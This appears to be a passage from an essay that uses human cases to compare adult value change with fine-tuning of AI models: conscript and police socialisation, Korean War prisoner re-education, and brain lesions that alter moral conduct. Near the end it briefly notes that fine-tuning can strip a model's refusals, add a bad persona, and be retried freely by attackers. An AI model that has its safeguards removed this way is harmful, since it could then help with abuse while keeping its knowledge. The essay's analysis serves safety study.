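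*Nation-Building Through Military Service* (Ronconi and Ramos-Toro, 2023) used a larger survey of 3,086 men and found that service raised national pride and attachment by 0.23 standard deviations but had no clear effect on civic values such as voting and opposing tax evasion. Former conscripts were also less uncomfortable about having neighbours from other social groups, which seems to conflict with the lower tolerance found in the smaller survey.

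The conscripts' views also depended on who was in power when they served. Men who served before the return to democracy had relatively worse civic values. Men who served under a protectionist government came to prefer more regulation, while those who served under a pro-market government came to dislike it. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro take this as evidence that the army instilled the government's ideology. These differences are the clearest sign in this research that a controller can change adults' values for decades, though the average change in national attachment was modest.

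These results need not contradict those from the English police. Trainees who already share an organisation's values have less room to move towards them, whereas a draft lottery also conscripts people who would never have applied. Argentina's conscripts were also younger than most of the trainees, and the army controlled far more of their daily lives.

### Hiring people who already agree

An employer that cannot change its recruits' values can hire people who already hold the values it wants, and such people often apply. *Late adolescents entering college intending a career as police officers* (Reny, Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys of more than 13 million American college entrants over 44 years. Those who planned to join the police already held more right-leaning views than their peers on subjects such as immigration, race relations and criminal justice. In Germany, *Conservative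 political orientation in the German police* (Bitterer and Kühne, 2026) used panel data from 1984 to 2020 and found that selection contributed to the police's stronger identification with conservative parties.

The best estimate of the relative size of selection and socialisation comes from Florida. *Police Work and Political Identity* (Goncalves and Tuttle, 2024) tracks the party registration of applicants who passed the police exam and applicants who failed it in the same year. Passing raised Republican registration by 1.6 percentage points. It raised the chance of ever working as a police officer by only 30 points, because some people who failed passed later and some who passed never joined. If passing affects politics only through police work, then the work itself raised Republican registration by 5.4 points (1.6 divided by 0.30, using unrounded figures).

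Florida's officers were 13.7 points more likely than voters overall to be registered Republicans. The job accounted for about 40 per cent of that gap and selection for the other 60. The job's effect was larger in departments with more Republican officers, and there was little sign of a similar effect among firefighters. Party registration is a poor measure of conscience, and the split could differ for other attitudes. But it roughly matches the results for the German conscripts, who differed from the civilians by 0.29 standard deviations before service and by at most a further 0.11 because of it. When people choose their organisation, selection seems to matter more than socialisation, though the work also has a substantial effect.

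A small calculation shows what an employer could achieve through hiring alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a force hires the fifth of its applicants who score highest on a test of obedience, and that scores correlate at 0.5 with how obedient people really are. In a normal distribution, the top fifth average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so the new recruits would be 0.5 × 1.40 = 0.70 standard deviations more obedient than the average applicant. If existing staff resemble the average applicant and the force replaces a tenth of its staff each year, the change in the whole workforce after five years is

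$$(1-0.9^5)\times0.70\approx0.29$$

The force could make this substantial shift without changing anyone's mind, but it would take years, and two-fifths of the staff would have to leave. The test would also have to work on applicants who want the job and can guess which answers the employer prefers.

Hiring also gives an employer less control than this suggests, because the work keeps changing people after they join. Goncalves and Tuttle show in a theoretical model that if police work makes officers less sympathetic to suspects, a department may do best to recruit people who are more sympathetic at the start than it wants them to be in the long run.

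Selection can operate even when service is compulsory. Germany let conscientious objectors do civilian service instead, which kept out of the army many of the men most likely to refuse an order to shoot.

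## The re-education of American prisoners in the Korean War

The Chinese army controlled its American prisoners in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 more completely than an army controls its recruits. Recruits get letters, leave and a date when their service ends, but the prisoners could count on none of these. The Chinese army decided what they ate, what news they heard and whom they lived with, and they did not know whether they would ever go home. The Chinese army also tried to convert them to communism. The prisoners cooperated a great deal, but almost none of them converted.

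### How the camps worked

Edgar Schein, a psychologist who had interviewed returning prisoners for the US Army in 1953, describes the programme in detail in *Brainwashing* (1960). In his account, the Chinese Communist Party developed its methods during China's civil war, when it was weak and had to win over captured enemies. It treated prisoners as misguided and promised leniency to those who studied and confessed. Schein says this produced many genuine converts among Chinese prisoners, who, unlike the Americans, could expect a place in the society they were joining.

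Many Americans expected torture or death if they were caught, and were surprised when Chinese soldiers welcomed them and congratulated them on their liberation. But most were captured in the winter of 1950–51, before there were proper camps, and had too little food, poor medical care and little protection from the cold. Schein reports that more than 40 per cent died within six months. The Chinese blamed these conditions on American bombing of their supply lines, and gave more food and medicine to men who cooperated.

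In the spring of 1951 the survivors moved to permanent camps on North Korea's border with China, where food, shelter and medical care improved sharply. Most prisoners went home in the exchanges of 1953, so a man captured in the first winter typically spent about two and a half years in captivity.

In the permanent camps, the Chinese began by removing the men's leaders, first the officers and later the sergeants and corporals. They put the remaining men in squads under low-ranking or cooperative prisoners. When a natural leader emerged, they usually found and moved him too. They also banned every activity they had not organised, including religious services.

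The Chinese often let prisoners know that informers had reported a private conversation, so no one could be sure of his friends. An interrogator might also show a man military information in a fellow prisoner's handwriting, without mentioning that the other prisoner had only copied it from a manual the Chinese already had.

The camp staff cut the men off from home by controlling their news and mail. The camp libraries held only pro-communist reading. The staff delivered a letter only if it contained bad news or nothing important. If a prisoner asked about his mail, they usually told him none had come, which implied that his family had abandoned him.

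Every day the men had to attend a lecture and then discuss its conclusions in a group. Much of the teaching was crude. One lecturer, for example, told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. The appeal for peace worked better, because many of the men were unsure why they were fighting in Korea. Most also had to write their life stories. Interrogators then blamed every misfortune in these stories on the American system, an explanation that appealed to some men who had joined the army after failing at other things.

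The Chinese began with small concessions and worked up to larger ones. As Global Dashboard describes it, a prisoner would first admit that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, and then share his views in a discussion group or a radio broadcast. Some concessions were almost impossible to avoid. According to Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, an article about a book by the researcher Albert Biderman, prisoners who wanted to write home had to use paper printed with doves of peace or include propaganda in their letters.

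A prisoner signed a long list of camp rules on arrival, and months later the commandant might accuse him of breaking one by spitting in a forbidden place. To escape serious punishment, he had to criticise himself in front of his company. Prisoners usually made fun of this ceremony by using slang, but Schein thinks watching it still lowered morale.

The Chinese rewarded cooperation with extra food, fresh fruit, cigarettes and more freedom to move around. The writer of the most pro-communist essay won food. The Chinese called cooperative prisoners "progressives" and gave them a peace dove to wear. They called stubborn prisoners "reactionaries" and sent the most persistent to separate compounds for hard labour. They occasionally staged mock executions to back up their threats.

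Farber, Harlow and West (1957), in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*, explain the prisoners' cooperation by ordinary principles of learning. Hunger and illness weakened a prisoner, he depended on his captors for everything, and he was afraid of dying or never going home. These conditions led him to cooperate by making any relief, such as food, sleep or even conversation, a powerful reward for doing what his captors wanted. The relief was unpredictable, which kept him hoping for it.

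The theory explains the men's behaviour in the camps well, but their behaviour after release less well. Unpredictable rewards should produce habits that are hard to unlearn, yet there is little sign that the men went on making propaganda at home.

### How many men cooperated

The US Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War accounts for every known American prisoner in *POW: The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955). Of the 7,190 men captured, 2,730 died, 4,428 came back and 21 refused to go home. The communists held the other 11 against their will and released them later. A 1998 count on the website Korean War Educator differs only slightly, with 7,140 captured and 4,418 returned. By the committee's count, the overall death rate was 38 per cent, so Schein's higher figure can only describe the men captured early in the war.

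The best evidence on conduct comes from Julius Segal's 1956 study for the Army, which Wolters (1971) summarises in *The Code of Conduct*. Segal examined the records of 3,323 returned soldiers, about 84 per cent of the Army's returnees by the committee's count. He classed men as participators if the Army had recommended them for court-martial or dishonourable discharge, and as resisters if the Army had recommended them for a decoration or they had committed at least two distinct acts of resistance.

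The table combines Segal's results with the committee's figures.

| Outcome | Men | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in captivity | 2,730 | 7,190 captured | 38% |
| Refused to go home | 21 | 4,460 survivors | 0.5% |
| Still suspected of serious misconduct after investigation | 192 | 4,428 returned | 4% |
| Participators (Segal) | about 500 | 3,323 soldiers | 15% |
| Resisters (Segal) | about 170 | 3,323 soldiers | 5% |
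| Neither (Segal) | about 2,660 | 3,323 soldiers | 80% |

The men in Segal's middle group had records that contained little against them, or contradictory reports, so the group could include both a man who had signed one petition and a man who had quietly refused to. Schein says most prisoners withdrew emotionally, cooperated enough to survive, and tried not to help the propaganda.

Smithsonian Magazine gives a much larger figure, reporting that 5,000 of the 7,200 prisoners either petitioned the US government to end the war or signed confessions. Only 4,460 prisoners survived, so at least 540 of those 5,000 would have to be men who died, and many of the deaths came in the first months, before the permanent camps opened. The number may have come from applying a rough percentage to the wrong total. Schein reports that estimates of the share who collaborated at least once ranged from 10 to 70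 per cent, depending on the definition, and 70 per cent of all 7,190 prisoners is 5,033. Applied only to the men who returned, the top of that range gives about 3,100.

Confessions can only have been a small part of any such total. China accused the United States of waging germ warfare and pressed captured airmen in particular to confess to it. The committee counted 78 men who were put under various forms of duress to confess, of whom 38 signed and 40 did not. The treatment could be extreme. In a U.S. Marine Corps history, Captain Ezell, who refused to give military information, describes five months of daily interrogation. His captors beat and kicked him and made him sit all day in the middle of the floor with his knees under his chin.

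### Who cooperated and who refused

Harsh treatment does not explain most of the cooperation. Segal compared 238 participators with 138 resisters and found that more than three-quarters of the participators had been threatened or physically abused little or not at all, and only 3 per cent had been severely mistreated. The resisters suffered most of the mistreatment, because the Chinese punished men for resisting. Promises of reward influenced 92 per cent of the participators and only 10 per cent of the resisters.

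These last two figures are less informative than they look. Segal had to judge afterwards what had influenced each man, and he could easily have concluded that a man who had cooperated and eaten well had done it for the food. The finding on mistreatment is probably more reliable, since other prisoners could see who got beaten.

Biderman's account, as Time reports it, seems to contradict Segal's. He found that the men who resisted hardest often later collaborated most seriously, because they drew more punishment than they could bear. Both accounts may be right, since Segal's participators were mostly ordinary soldiers who accepted favours, while Biderman's description fits the men whom interrogators singled out for a confession.

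Resisters and participators did not differ significantly in age, education, religion, rank or length of service, so an army could not have used their files to pick out the resisters. The committee noticed that men who had belonged to the same unit for years looked after one another and cooperated little with the Chinese. This agrees with the laboratory finding that even one ally helps people hold out against a group, and it explains why the Chinese worked so hard to break up friendships.

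Refusal did not always come from conscience. According to Wolters' summary, Schein's resisters included religious and ethical idealists, but also men who had always obstructed any kind of authority. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, cited by Farber and colleagues, similarly saw significant antisocial tendencies in a large share of the most aggressive resisters. An organisation that screens out awkward recruits may therefore lose some of the people who would have refused its worst orders.

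Many of those who cooperated did not realise what they were contributing to. A prisoner who could not safely ask a friend for advice had trouble judging whether a petition for peace was harmless, and Schein attributes much of the collaboration to poor judgement of this kind. But some prisoners knowingly betrayed others. The committee describes an enlisted man who informed on prisoners planning to escape and had asked to run a network of spies in his camp.

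### What the prisoners believed

Schein says the programme achieved "virtually none" of the ideological conversion it aimed at. The committee calls the share of sincere converts infinitesimal, and Biderman puts the number who succumbed to brainwashing at twelve. So the Chinese got the conduct they wanted from many men but hardly changed the men's values.

The committee thought few of the 21 prisoners who refused to go home were sincere converts, though they are the obvious candidates. Some faced accusations of informing, which gave them good reason to avoid other returning prisoners. Farber and colleagues also doubt that all of them had changed their minds. Most of the 21 eventually left China, and the first three were back in the United States in 1955. Their return is only weak evidence about what they believed in 1953, since a sincere convert might also have become homesick or disappointed.

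Captivity did affect the other men after their release. Schein and his fellow researchers found the returning men emotionally closed off and unwilling to get involved with other people, and some did worse on tests of thinking. In some cases, it took them weeks or months to be comfortable in close relationships again. But this damage came from isolation and hardship, and it did not bring them any closer to communism.

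### Civilians in Chinese prisons

China also arrested several hundred Western missionaries, businessmen, doctors and scholars on the mainland, and some defended their captors after being released. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, studied American civilians whom China had held for three to five years. When they reached Hong Kong, a few insisted that they had been spies and that China had treated them leniently. There was no evidence that they had spied, and their imprisonment had been brutal.

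The imprisoned Western civilians were under much closer pressure than the soldiers. The authorities put a Westerner in a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform and whose progress depended on his. His cellmates insulted him, sometimes beat him, and demanded a sincere confession without telling him what to confess. If he wore manacles, he needed their help to eat and use the toilet. This went on day and night for weeks or months. A soldier could joke with other Americans about the morning's lecture, but a civilian in such a cell had no one with him who shared his views.

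Schein divides the process into two phases. In the first, exhaustion, humiliation and isolation undermined the prisoner's confidence in himself and his beliefs. In the second, he began to see his cellmates as people honestly trying to improve, and he tried to understand how they saw him. He had to accept that something he had really done was criminal from the Communist point of view. For example, an innocent letter home about a trip through farmland might have given economic information to the enemy.

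The accusations drew on values that the prisoners already held. Hardly anyone objects to unselfishness, and nobody lives up to it completely. Cellmates pointed out to priests that the priests' missions employed Chinese servants. They also treated it as a sign of selfishness when a prisoner took up too much room while asleep. Much of the change may therefore have been in how prisoners judged their own past, rather than in their basic values.

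What happened after their release partly supports this. Several of the Americans who had come out sympathetic to communism later wondered how they could have believed what they had professed. Several others wavered between the two sides. A third group still believed that they had been guilty and that China had treated them leniently. Schein says the changes in these people centred on ethical principles that communism shares with other value systems. The most durable changes were therefore those that fitted what the prisoners, or the people around them at home, could already accept.

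Even in the prisons, conversion was rare. According to Schein, perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process, nearly all the successful cases came from one prison in Peking, and genuine change also required some predisposition in the prisoner. For many others, study and criticism were an empty daily ritual.

Confession was far more common than belief. Lifton interviewed 25 Western civilians whom China had expelled, and according to Wolters every one of them had made an incriminating confession. A French doctor gave a false account of espionage within two days. An Italian priest, Father Luca, had resolved beforehand to say nothing false and held out for two weeks. Lifton found that no type of character was immune. People with a strong sense of who they were resisted best, while those prone to guilt and shame were easier to influence.

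Lifton also interviewed 15 Chinese intellectuals who had gone through reform at universities, where they had to denounce their fathers in a final confession. Doing so violated one of the deepest obligations in Chinese culture, but many belonged to a generation that was already rebelling against tradition. The programme supported a break with tradition that they had already partly made.

### The dispute over brainwashing

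The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English, from a Chinese phrase for cleansing the mind, and used it in the title of a book in 1951. It became popular after the airmen confessed and the 21 refused to go home. Wolters found that the focus of news releases about prisoners shifted as the war ended, from enemy atrocities (more than 70 per cent of releases early on) to misconduct by the prisoners themselves (more than 76 per cent by 1954). The writer Eugene Kinkead saw the misconduct as a massive moral failure and blamed American institutions.

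Others suspected a secret science based on the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov's conditioning experiments. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination* points out that attempts to define the word scientifically only strengthened the public's impression that something mysterious lay behind it.

The researchers who interviewed the prisoners found nothing mysterious in the methods used on them. Schein concludes that these methods were neither new nor irresistible. In *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein*, an anonymous reviewer for the CIA likewise saw no evidence that psychologists or other scientists played a significant part in designing them. On this view, the Chinese had learned how to use small groups by trial and error. The reviewer considered it an open question how far such pressure can make people accept an idea against their will.

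The interviews with returning soldiers cannot fully settle whether the prisoners' beliefs had changed. Intelligence officers, psychiatrists and psychologists questioned the men in Korea, in Japan and on the ships home. A man who had come to believe in communism had good reason to hide it, because he might face a court martial and the government refused special compensation to anyone who had willingly helped the enemy. The same penalties gave a man who had informed for cigarettes good reason to say that the Chinese had forced him. Nobody had measured the prisoners' beliefs before their capture, and those who had died could not be interviewed.

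The studies of civilians have a different weakness, which is how their subjects were selected. Schein and colleagues spoke to only 15 people, chosen because they had felt the full force of the programme, so their results cannot show how often it worked. Lifton met his subjects after they had left China. Chinese intellectuals who fled to Hong Kong were presumably among those least convinced by reform, and he had no access to people who had stayed because they believed.

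Among the soldiers, at least, secret conversion would have to have been very common to change the result. Even if all 21 men who refused to go home were sincere converts, and there were ten secret converts for each of them, the total would be 231 out of 4,460 survivors, or about 5 per cent.

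## Brain damage that changes an adult's moral behaviour

Interrogators in the Chinese camps controlled almost everything around a prisoner, but they could affect his brain only through what he saw, heard, ate and suffered. Fine-tuning directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour. The nearest human equivalent is brain injury or disease, which sometimes changes how adults treat other people without any persuasion.

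Much of the research concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. Tumours, burst blood vessels, strokes and head injuries can all damage it. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, list the changes that reliably follow damage on both sides: blunted emotion, irritability, bad decisions, inappropriate social behaviour, difficulty in pursuing goals and a lack of insight.

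### A man who still knew the rules

The best-known modern patient is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Damasio calls him Elliot in "A Modern Phineas Gage", a chapter of *Descartes' Error* (1994). EVR had been a good husband and father and a role model to younger colleagues. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour the size of a small orange, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged.

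Afterwards he lost one job after another, put all his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt, and was divorced twice. His intelligence was still well above average. Eslinger and Damasio called the condition "acquired sociopathy".

They checked whether EVR had forgotten how people ought to behave. They asked, for example, whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be caught, and he answered much as the laboratory staff would have. Jeffrey Saver, a colleague of Damasio's, later gave him five more tests. In one, EVR had to describe what might happen after a bank teller handed someone too much money, and he considered the consequences more often than the comparison group did. In another, he had to say whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. His reasoning scored between the fourth and fifth stages of a five-stage scale, and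 only about 11 per cent of middle-class American men reach the fifth by the age of 36.

He seemed to have lost the ability to feel emotion. He described the ruin of his life without distress, and told the researchers that topics that had once moved him no longer caused any reaction. In one test, he listed plenty of sensible options, then added, "I still wouldn't know what to do!"

"Sociopathy" is a rather misleading name for EVR's condition. He mostly harmed himself and his family, and nothing in Damasio's account suggests that he had become cruel or more willing to carry out a wicked order. He would also have been little use to an employer who wanted a less scrupulous clerk, because he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort files.

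### Damage in infancy

Neurologists at the University of Iowa, Damasio among them, later examined two young adults who had suffered frontal damage before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally, but both stole, lied and attacked or threatened people, and neither showed any guilt.

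Unlike EVR, the patients with early damage also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. They treated dilemmas mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. The same neurologists had studied more than 25 people whose brains were damaged in adulthood, and these people generally did not steal or attack anyone. A later study, described in the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, had a similar result. One participant with early damage thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss.

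This evidence comes from only two patients, whose injuries differed from each other's and from EVR's. But the most likely explanation is that adults keep the moral knowledge and some of the habits they acquired before the injury, while a child with this damage never acquires them properly. Similarly, a model that has lost its refusals can keep what it learned about harm in pretraining.

### Judgements about harming one person to save several

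Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six people with adult damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides with twelve healthy people and twelve who had damage elsewhere in the brain. A clinician, using interviews and reports from relatives, rated five of the six ventromedial patients as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. So most of these six had largely lost the feeling of guilt, which is one part of conscience.

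Everyone judged 50 scenarios. The groups did not differ significantly on those without a moral question, or on those where the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person and away from five. They differed on 13 hard cases of direct harm, such as smothering one's own baby to save a group of people. The patients' odds of accepting the harmful act were 4.70 times those of the healthy group. If healthy people accepted it 20 per cent of the time (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.25, and the patients' rate would be

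$$\frac{0.25\times4.70}{1+0.25\times4.70}\approx0.54$$

The difference is large, though with six patients it only just reached statistical significance. It appeared in all 13 cases, so chance is a less likely explanation. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* also lists several later studies that found the same tendency in people with frontal damage.

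All six patients rejected the act in all eight easier cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. So even with severe damage to guilt and empathy, they upheld the clearest prohibitions, at least when answering a questionnaire. Participants in the video-meeting experiment also mostly upheld clear prohibitions when four actors contradicted them.

Accepting one death to prevent five is a respectable moral position, so the patients' answers do not show that they had become worse people. The dilemmas were also hypothetical. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split real money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that this seems opposite to the dilemma result, since rejecting an offer costs the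 patient money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the rejections to poorly controlled anger. A person who accepts hypothetical harm more readily but reacts angrily to actual unfair treatment would not be reliably obedient.

Damage to the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory, can shift moral judgement in the other direction. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that people with this damage approved of harming one person to save others significantly less often than healthy people did, and showed more emotional arousal while deciding.

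### Lesions that came before crimes

A few people turn to crime after brain damage. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, found 17 published cases in which the timing clearly linked a lesion to criminal behaviour in a previously normal person. No single brain region was damaged in all 17 cases.

To find what the lesions had in common, the researchers used scans of healthy people at rest to identify regions whose activity rose and fell together with activity at each lesion's location. All 17 locations were connected to the same network, which includes regions involved in moral judgement, weighing up options and understanding other people's minds. This pattern differed from that of lesions that cause four other conditions, and it also appeared in 23 further cases where the timing was less certain.

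This is decent evidence about where in the brain such damage matters, but it cannot show how often it leads to crime, because doctors write up the patient who commits a murder after a stroke and not the many who behave as before. According to *Searching for the neural causes of criminal behavior* (2018), a commentary published alongside the study, only a small fraction of patients with a lesion in any given location show criminal behaviour.

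In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*, the neuropsychologist Huw Williams says the risk of crime after brain injury is usually about twice the normal level. If 2 per cent of comparable uninjured people would commit a crime over some period (again an invented figure), then 4 per cent of injured people would, and 96 per cent would not. The injury may not cause all of this increase, because people who fight or drive drunk are more likely both to hurt their heads and to break the law.

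Later studies have not agreed on a single area of the brain. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the same 17 lesions using scans taken during tasks, and the resulting maps overlapped only weakly. Filley (2026), in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime*, reports that the most common site of damage in 17 such cases was the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects an emotion centre to the frontal lobe. He adds that many people with damage there commit no violent crime.

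Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, studied 61 lesions that preceded new aggression and found two separate networks. Their sample included 29 patients from an earlier study of criminal behaviour, so the two studies are only partly independent.

### Frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia slowly destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. Relatives of people with the behavioural form often notice a change in conduct first, while memory stays fairly good.

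The disease seems to affect judgements that remained intact in the six patients with ventromedial damage. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients accepted direct harm more often than healthy people, even in the easy cases, where there was little reason to accept it. Those who accepted it more often tended to have less tissue in the ventromedial area. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review of such studies, reports that patients often treat accidental harm as intentional and failed attempts to harm someone as permissible. Part of the change may therefore come from misunderstanding other people's intentions rather than from indifference to them.

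Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked the families of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement, how much the patient still seemed like the same person. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes the study as a follow-up to an online survey in which people treated moral traits as the most essential part of identity. The families' answers agreed with the survey, since moral change made patients seem like somebody else more than memory loss did.

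These are relatives' impressions, and someone who has become callous is also harder to live with, which may affect their answers. Still, they are relevant to the distinction between changing the values of a person or model and replacing that person or model. A patient may keep most of their memories, yet the family feels that another person has taken the patient's place. People might well say that a fine-tuned model has been replaced, too, if it keeps its knowledge but loses its scruples.

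### Drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs and brain stimulation would suit a controller better than a lesion, because they need not destroy brain tissue. Their known effects on moral judgement are small or brief, and are sometimes the opposite of what a controller with bad intentions would want. In a 2010 experiment led by the psychologist Molly Crockett, healthy volunteers who took a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, became more likely to judge harmful acts forbidden when the harm was emotionally vivid.

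In the same year, Liane Young used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain area behind the right ear that helps people think about others' intentions. Volunteers then judged failed attempts to harm someone a little more leniently. Both experiments measured judgements soon after the treatment, so they don't show whether the effects last.

Some famous results in this field have also failed to replicate. A 2005 experiment found that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting with money, but a much larger repeat, published in 2020, found no overall effect. Miller and colleagues note that stimulating the frontal lobes has had limited success in moderating aggression, which is a simpler aim than changing someone's principles.

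The effects of long-term drug use are harder to interpret. Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found that 20 alcohol-dependent patients accepted direct harm for the greater good more often than 20 matched controls. Drinking may have caused the difference, or people who are less troubled by harm may be more likely to drink heavily. Such a shift can also happen without brain damage. *The Causal Role of Right Frontopolar Cortex in Moral Judgment* cites earlier work in which putting people in a good mood had a similar effect.

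### What a controller would need

An adult's conscience depends on brain tissue that a tumour or a disease can destroy, and good character does not protect against this. EVR's behaviour changed without any argument or threat. Patients with ventromedial damage cannot be relied on to notice such a change, because a lack of insight is a common result of the damage.

But no employer could use such damage, because a lesion removes functions without putting any chosen behaviour in their place, and the functions that restrain people overlap with those they need to plan a day's work. Losing the capacity for guilt does not make someone loyal or teach them to falsify only one kind of document. Fine-tuning can install a particular behaviour and leave most of a model's other abilities intact, and Nadaf could add or block a bad persona by editing a small part of a model's internal state. Neurologists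 have no comparable target, as the scattered lesions in the criminal cases show.

A controller would also have no way to search for one. Researchers who attack a model can try dozens of settings, restarting from the original file after each failure. A surgeon cannot put tissue back, so each brain allows only one attempt, and the next brain would be slightly different.

In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons performed lobotomies, which damage the frontal lobes, on tens of thousands of psychiatric patients. Many became quieter and easier for an institution to manage. They also became apathetic and often unable to work, so the operation could not have produced a police force that was both docile and able to do its job.

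Adults' values may be durable partly because nobody has a precise physical means of changing them. Conscience has never been tested against such an intervention, so we can't infer that it is tough in itself. One could yet be developed. Miller and colleagues hope that their two networks will guide treatments that use focused stimulation to reduce aggression. If doctors ever learn to strengthen a patient's restraint reliably in this way, someone else may be able to use the same knowledge to weaken it.
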